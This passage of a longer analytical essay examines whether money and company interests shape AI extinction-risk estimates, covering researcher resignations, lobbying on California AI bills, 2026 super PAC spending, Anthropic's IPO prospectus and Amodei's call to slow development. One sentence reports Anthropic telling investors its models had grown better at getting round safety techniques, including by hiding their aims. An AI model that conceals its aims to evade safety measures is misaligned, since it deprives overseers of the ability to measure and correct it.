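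Alexander says Daniel Kokotajlo refused to make that promise when he left OpenAI in 2024, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Kokotajlo then started a nonprofit that warns about AI, and now puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%.

The refusal is good evidence that he means what he says, because few people would risk $2 million to support a claim they didn't believe. It is weaker evidence of how holding the shares affected his estimate. Judging that would require one estimate from before he joined OpenAI and another from his time there. If he already thought disaster was likely when OpenAI hired him, neither acquiring the shares nor being ready to lose them changed his estimate much.

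Jacob Coxon's sacrifice is harder to measure. Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars in shares when he left Anthropic in September 2026. But Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, points out that Coxon was 27 and had worked there for only four months. Technology companies commonly make new staff wait a year before they own any of their shares. Coxon may therefore have given up the prospect of a fortune rather than one he already owned, though that is still a real loss.

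Four months is also a short time for an employer to change what someone thinks. Going from a near-zero risk estimate to terror in that time would be remarkable, and Coxon was more likely uneasy from the start. Bode, who regards the whole alarm as baseless, complains that such people speak up only "after years of making a ton of money", which hardly describes Coxon's four months at Anthropic.

Someone who gives up one financial interest may also gain another. If Karpf was right that Coxon would soon have another well-paid job in AI safety, resigning cost him less than it appeared to, and his next salary may depend on his staying worried. Kokotajlo's nonprofit gives him a similar interest. But both became alarmed before any new job existed, so a new job can only help explain why they stay alarmed.

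Evan Hubinger published his estimate of more than 10% while still working at Anthropic. If shares in an AI company reliably pushed people towards near-zero estimates, he should have sounded much calmer than Coxon, who had given up his shares. Both worked for Anthropic and spoke out in the same week, so differences in the public evidence can't have hidden such an effect.

But two people who chose to speak out are a poor sample of Anthropic's staff. Someone whose job is to make AI safe was probably worried about it before Anthropic hired him. He also risks little by voicing a fear that his chief executive shares. A senior engineer at Meta who gave the same figure in 2023, when LeCun was calling the idea preposterous, would have risked more.

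### Who gets counted

Nearly all the people who left in these cases were worried when they left, because news outlets cover resignations over a danger, not employees who stop worrying about one. Alexander says that dozens more have left AI companies to raise the alarm. Measuring how working at an AI company changes people's risk estimates would also require counting those who became less worried there.

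Suppose that over a year, 100 researchers at a company become more worried and 100 become less worried by the same amount. Ten of those who became more worried resign and publish open letters, while everyone else keeps working. Newspapers would report ten people whose estimates had risen and none whose estimates had fallen, although the average among the researchers hadn't changed.

If motivated reasoning explains low risk estimates, some people should join an AI company worried and gradually talk themselves out of it. Christiano's softer tone is at most a mild example, and Amodei became more worried after founding a company. Matthew Barnett doubted AI risk before he founded his company, Mechanize. He and Amodei both seem to have founded businesses that suited their existing beliefs, so neither is a clear case of a founder changing his mind because of his company.

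Some people who could support the charge of motivated reasoning against high estimates also go unheard. A safety researcher who decides that the danger is exaggerated might lose a job and some friends by saying so, and has no misconduct to expose, so the easiest course is to move quietly to another kind of work. A fair count would have to find these people and ask when they changed their minds, preferably checking their answers against something they wrote at the time, since people remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were.

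## What companies do and what warnings gain them

Companies leave far more records than a safety researcher who quietly changes jobs. They write to legislators about bills and must publish a list of risks before selling shares to the public, and their executives and investors fund election campaigns. These records show what companies and the people behind them will pay for or give up, so they are the best place to test the accusation of regulatory capture.

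### Two California bills

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a careless developer whose model caused mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents.

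In 2025, the US House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Opposed it | Lobbied against it, then called it a positive step | Its lobbyists backed the ban |
| Google | Opposed it | Did not endorse it | Its lobbyists backed the ban |
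| OpenAI | Opposed it | Asked the governor to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead | Had asked for federal relief from state laws |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then gave cautious support | Endorsed it | Opposed the ban |

Both bills placed few requirements on small developers. In 2024 only a handful of companies could spend $100 million on training a model, and most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. David Sacks's complaint that Anthropic was using fear to burden start-ups therefore does not fit these bills well. Anthropic supported rules that applied to itself, and because it was much smaller than Google or Meta in 2024, the cost of lawyers and auditors would have been a heavier burden for it.

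The accusation could still hold in a subtler form, because a company's most dangerous rival may be a large one. Meta gave away models that competed with the ones Anthropic sold, and SB 1047's liability for catastrophic damage might have led Meta to stop. Small firms that built their products on Meta's free models could then have suffered even though the bill didn't cover them. This explanation fits SB 53 less well, because that bill contains no such liability and publishing a safety plan is about as easy for Meta as for Anthropic.

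Anthropic already published a safety framework of the kind SB 53 requires, so its endorsement of the bill is weak evidence of sincerity. SB 1047 would have demanded more of the company, but Anthropic had asked Wiener to soften it before giving its support. The original version let the state sue over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred, and Wiener largely removed that power. Even then, Dario Amodei told Newsom only that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and that he wasn't certain. A company might have done this because it was worried about catastrophe but disliked clumsy rules, or because it wanted credit for supporting a law it had made less burdensome.

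OpenAI's record seems to give more reason to doubt its warnings. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the Senate to license powerful AI models, and he signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. OpenAI later opposed a bill that would have bound it, arguing that rules on such dangers should be federal. That is a respectable view, but Congress was not about to pass any such rules.

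Chip export controls fit the suspicion about Anthropic better than either bill does. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) lists them, along with transparency laws, among the policies that Anthropic and other safety advocates have pushed for. The controls keep advanced chips from Chinese AI developers, who compete with Anthropic, while chip makers such as Nvidia lose sales. Someone who feared a reckless race with China would want the same controls. Amodei now thinks that all these measures are "not enough" and has moved on to proposals that would burden his own company more.

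### Campaign money in 2026

By 2026, AI money was paying for both sides of the argument over regulation. Most of it went through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts total spending by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs at $250 million. Cryptocurrency groups spent $170 million of that, which leaves about $80 million for AI.

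The largest AI political spending network, Leading the Future, opposes state regulation and wants a single, lighter set of national rules. Its main opponent, Public First, supports candidates who favour AI safety laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's advocacy arm in February 2026. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) traces both networks' spending through campaign finance records. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises his analysis, much of Leading the Future's money came from an OpenAI executive and investors in the company. The network also moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group alleges broke disclosure rules.

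The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had written an AI safety bill aimed at the largest developers, was running for Congress. Leading the Future opposed him, and he lost in June. He told Sledge that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". By late October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and had $34 million left. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost in November. Public First, which received money from part of the AI industry, called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation.

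This spending counts against the idea that the industry as a whole frightens people in order to get regulated. People with much to gain from OpenAI's success spent heavily to stop the kind of law that its chief executive's warnings seemed to invite. They evidently expected strict rules to cost them money. But OpenAI was not the donor, and an executive can disagree with his employer about politics. A light national law that cancelled stricter state laws could also suit large companies well.

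Anthropic's $20 million is a better sign of what a company wanted, because the money came from the company itself. The sum is small for Anthropic, which raised thousands of times as much from investors that November.

### Extinction as a risk to investors

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must file a prospectus that describes its business and what could go wrong. In September 2026, in the week of Jacob Coxon's resignation, Semafor wondered in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how Anthropic's and OpenAI's lawyers would handle the risk of extinction in these filings. The State of AI, a small news site, expected them to describe it as ordinary business risks such as lawsuits, regulation and reputational damage, because the rules are written as if losing money were the worst outcome for an investor.

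In the prospectus it published on 26 October, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also told investors that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims, and that this might make their safety harder to measure. The insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. The risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

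The law gives Anthropic a strong reason to make this statement, even though it appears to go against the company's interest. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves out an important risk and then loses value, so lawyers list almost every risk they can think of. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share sales, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that sprawling lists are common. Anthropic had even less choice than most companies because, as Nolan notes, Amodei has publicly put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%, and newspapers around the world had reported Evan Hubinger's estimate. Leaving the subject out of the prospectus would have strengthened any shareholder's lawsuit.

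Anthropic might have published the same sentence whether it was being honest, was exaggerating for publicity or privately thought extinction was nonsense, so the sentence is very weak evidence of which kind of company it is.

What Anthropic's filing emphasizes may be more revealing, since the law gives the company some choice there. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who thinks the danger from AI is very serious, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentions extinction only briefly and tries to sound like a normal company. He thinks it plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company explains at length what investors might lose but says little about what everyone else might. He would like AI companies to publish a second prospectus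 for the public.

Anthropic's prospectus seems to mention extinction only about as much as its lawyers needed, which suggests that the company did not expect the subject to attract investors. But lawyers also cut colourful language from a prospectus because every claim in it can end up in court, so a company that used fear as advertising might still have kept it for interviews.

OpenAI could provide a useful comparison. It announced in June that it had filed its own paperwork to go public (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*). If its prospectus describes extinction in much the same words as Anthropic's, the law probably explains the wording in both.

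### The share sale

The warnings did not prevent a record sale. On 18 November, Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the expected range, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The shares rose on their first day, CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the sale had closed. The public offering raised about $93.5 billion, of which nearly $2 billion went to selling shareholders. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price.

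Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in May, before the September warnings, and at about 55% more in November. Critics who see the warnings as a sales pitch can cite this rise, but revenue growth alone could explain it. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. AI shares also fell during the September warnings, and the November valuation was below the $2 trillion that had seemed possible in September.

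No published study seems to have measured whether public warnings of catastrophe raise an AI company's valuation, attract customers or help it hire. The effect on valuation has become easier to study, because researchers can now compare Anthropic's share price with those of other AI companies in the hours after an alarming statement by one of its executives. They would need a fair number of warnings, preferably on days without other news, and a warning that repeated a familiar figure might not affect the price.

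Candour about AI risk may help companies most in hiring. A researcher who fears AI would presumably rather work for an employer who takes the fear seriously, and a few hundred such people can be worth a great deal to a company. It is unknown whether researchers choose employers for this reason often enough to affect Anthropic's profits.

Two months after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed Geoffrey Hinton's risk estimate as unscientific, Nvidia bought shares in Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a similar estimate. Nvidia presumably wants Anthropic to thrive and buy more chips, whatever Huang thinks of Amodei's fears.

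### What warnings do to audiences

One charge against high estimates of AI risk is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm that AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people from the United States and Britain, which they describe in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They registered their plans in advance, which stops researchers from choosing the most convenient analysis afterwards.

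Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, and others about the benefits of AI. They then said how much various dangers worried them. Those who had read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. Every group was much more concerned about present harms than about extinction.

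This large, randomized study is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction charge, that fear of extinction pushes other fears out of people's minds. But Lennard and AlgorithmWatch are mostly concerned with politicians and the press, whose attention may be more limited. A person answering a questionnaire can report being very worried about any number of dangers, while a Senate committee can hold only so many hearings and a newspaper has only one front page. Reading headlines is also weak exposure compared with the weeks of coverage that followed Coxon's resignation.

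Testing the charge that warnings serve as advertising requires a different experiment. Researchers could show people the same AI product with or without a statement from its maker that the technology might one day kill everyone, then ask how capable the product seems and how much they would pay for it. Nobody appears to have published such a study.

The closest research is on more familiar products. Yael Steinhart, Ziv Carmon and Yaacov Trope found in *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time* (2013) that a health warning in an advertisement made products such as cigarettes less appealing to people who expected to have them soon. When people expected to wait, the warning could make the product more appealing, apparently because it made them trust the advertisement. AI companies might benefit from the same trust, since extinction seems remote to many buyers. But smokers already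 know what a cigarette does, so these experiments didn't test the critics' claim that danger makes an AI system seem more powerful.

The companies' advertisements suggest that they don't expect danger to impress ordinary customers. Serazio, who calls the warnings part of a sales pitch, has studied more than seventy television commercials for AI. He found themes such as empowerment and efficiency, and he describes everyday scenes such as organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. When companies pay for airtime, they apparently prefer to make AI look useful and friendly. They may say something different to investors, who care more about how large the market could become.

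### The call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, between Coxon's resignation and the share sale, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer and that work on preventing disasters needed time to keep up. He acknowledged that people accused Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture when it argued for regulation. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis all expressed agreement the same day.

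In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow. It had just had two profitable quarters and was telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion a year. A company in the lead has more reason than its rivals to suggest that everyone slow down. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

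A general slowdown could also save every company money. Suppose two companies each plan to spend $50 billion on their next models. If both slow down, each spends $30 billion and keeps its customers, so each is $20 billion better off. If only one slows down, it saves $20 billion but loses $40 billion of sales to the other. Companies that cared only about profit would therefore welcome a joint slowdown but wouldn't slow down alone.

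Anthropic has behaved much like this. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. A sincerely worried company might make the same choice, since slowing down alone could hand the lead to somebody less careful. In July senior employees of several AI companies had signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. A company's refusal to slow down first and its calls for everyone to slow down are therefore both weak evidence about whether it is sincere. If Anthropic held back a profitable model while its rivals released theirs, that would be much stronger evidence of sincerity.

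American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they offer customers, and Amodei knew that a pact between AI companies to slow down might break it. He wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks between the companies or at least enabled them, and he asked for a narrow waiver of the law for safety discussions. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. A waiver that let the largest companies discuss how fast to develop their products could be useful to them for other purposes, and how useful would depend on what it allowed and who observed the talks.

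But Amodei was interested in cooperation before his company existed. Alexander quotes him asking in 2017, when he had no lead to protect, how to make rival AI developers cooperate on safety.

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they hope to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement, largely in public on 12 September, and that a slowdown would make subscriptions worth less. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. They also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated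 antitrust laws* (2026).

The plaintiffs still have to prove that there was an agreement, and four executives praising the same essay may not amount to one. Even so, the call to slow down has brought a lawsuit that is expensive to defend, and customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times what they lost. Amodei foresaw the problem and published the essay anyway, two months before the most important share sale in his company's history. This counts somewhat in favour of his sincerity, but less so if he thought the possible gains were larger than the possible losses, and with a $30 trillion market in view they might have been.

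Anthropic more clearly lost business over a different principle when it refused to let the US government use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could drive away customers even if it won in court. The episode shows that the company will sometimes give up revenue for something it says it believes, but the limits it defended concern what people do with AI, so they are weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks extinction is.

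### One company, several stakes

People connected to OpenAI have publicly taken different positions on AI. Altman welcomed a slowdown in September, while one of the company's executives had helped fund a campaign against AI laws. Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of OpenAI's controlling foundation, was telling audiences that the risk of an AI takeover was high. Anyone claiming that OpenAI's stake explains its view of the danger would first have to specify which of these views they mean.

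Much of the confusion comes from treating the risk as a single number. An estimate of extinction within ten years combines the chance that someone builds extremely powerful AI in that time with the chance that it then kills everyone. A company that sells AI wants investors to think the first chance is high, because they are paying for powerful AI, and wants customers, insurers and regulators to think the second is low. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's business plan depends on AI that improves itself, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. But he thinks the prospectus treats controlling such systems as a fairly ordinary problem.

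Suppose an executive would, if she were unbiased, put the first chance at 30% and the second at 20%, which makes the overall risk 6%. Because she owns shares, she instead doubles the first figure to 60% and halves the second to 10%. Her estimate of the overall risk is still 6%, although her stake has distorted both judgements.

Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), shows how a company might come to favour this combination without any dishonesty. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that the danger depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it. This is probably true, and Hinton or Yoshua Bengio could accept it. It is also the most convenient belief for a careful AI company, because it implies that the danger is large enough to justify the company's existence but that, in the right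 hands, the work can continue.
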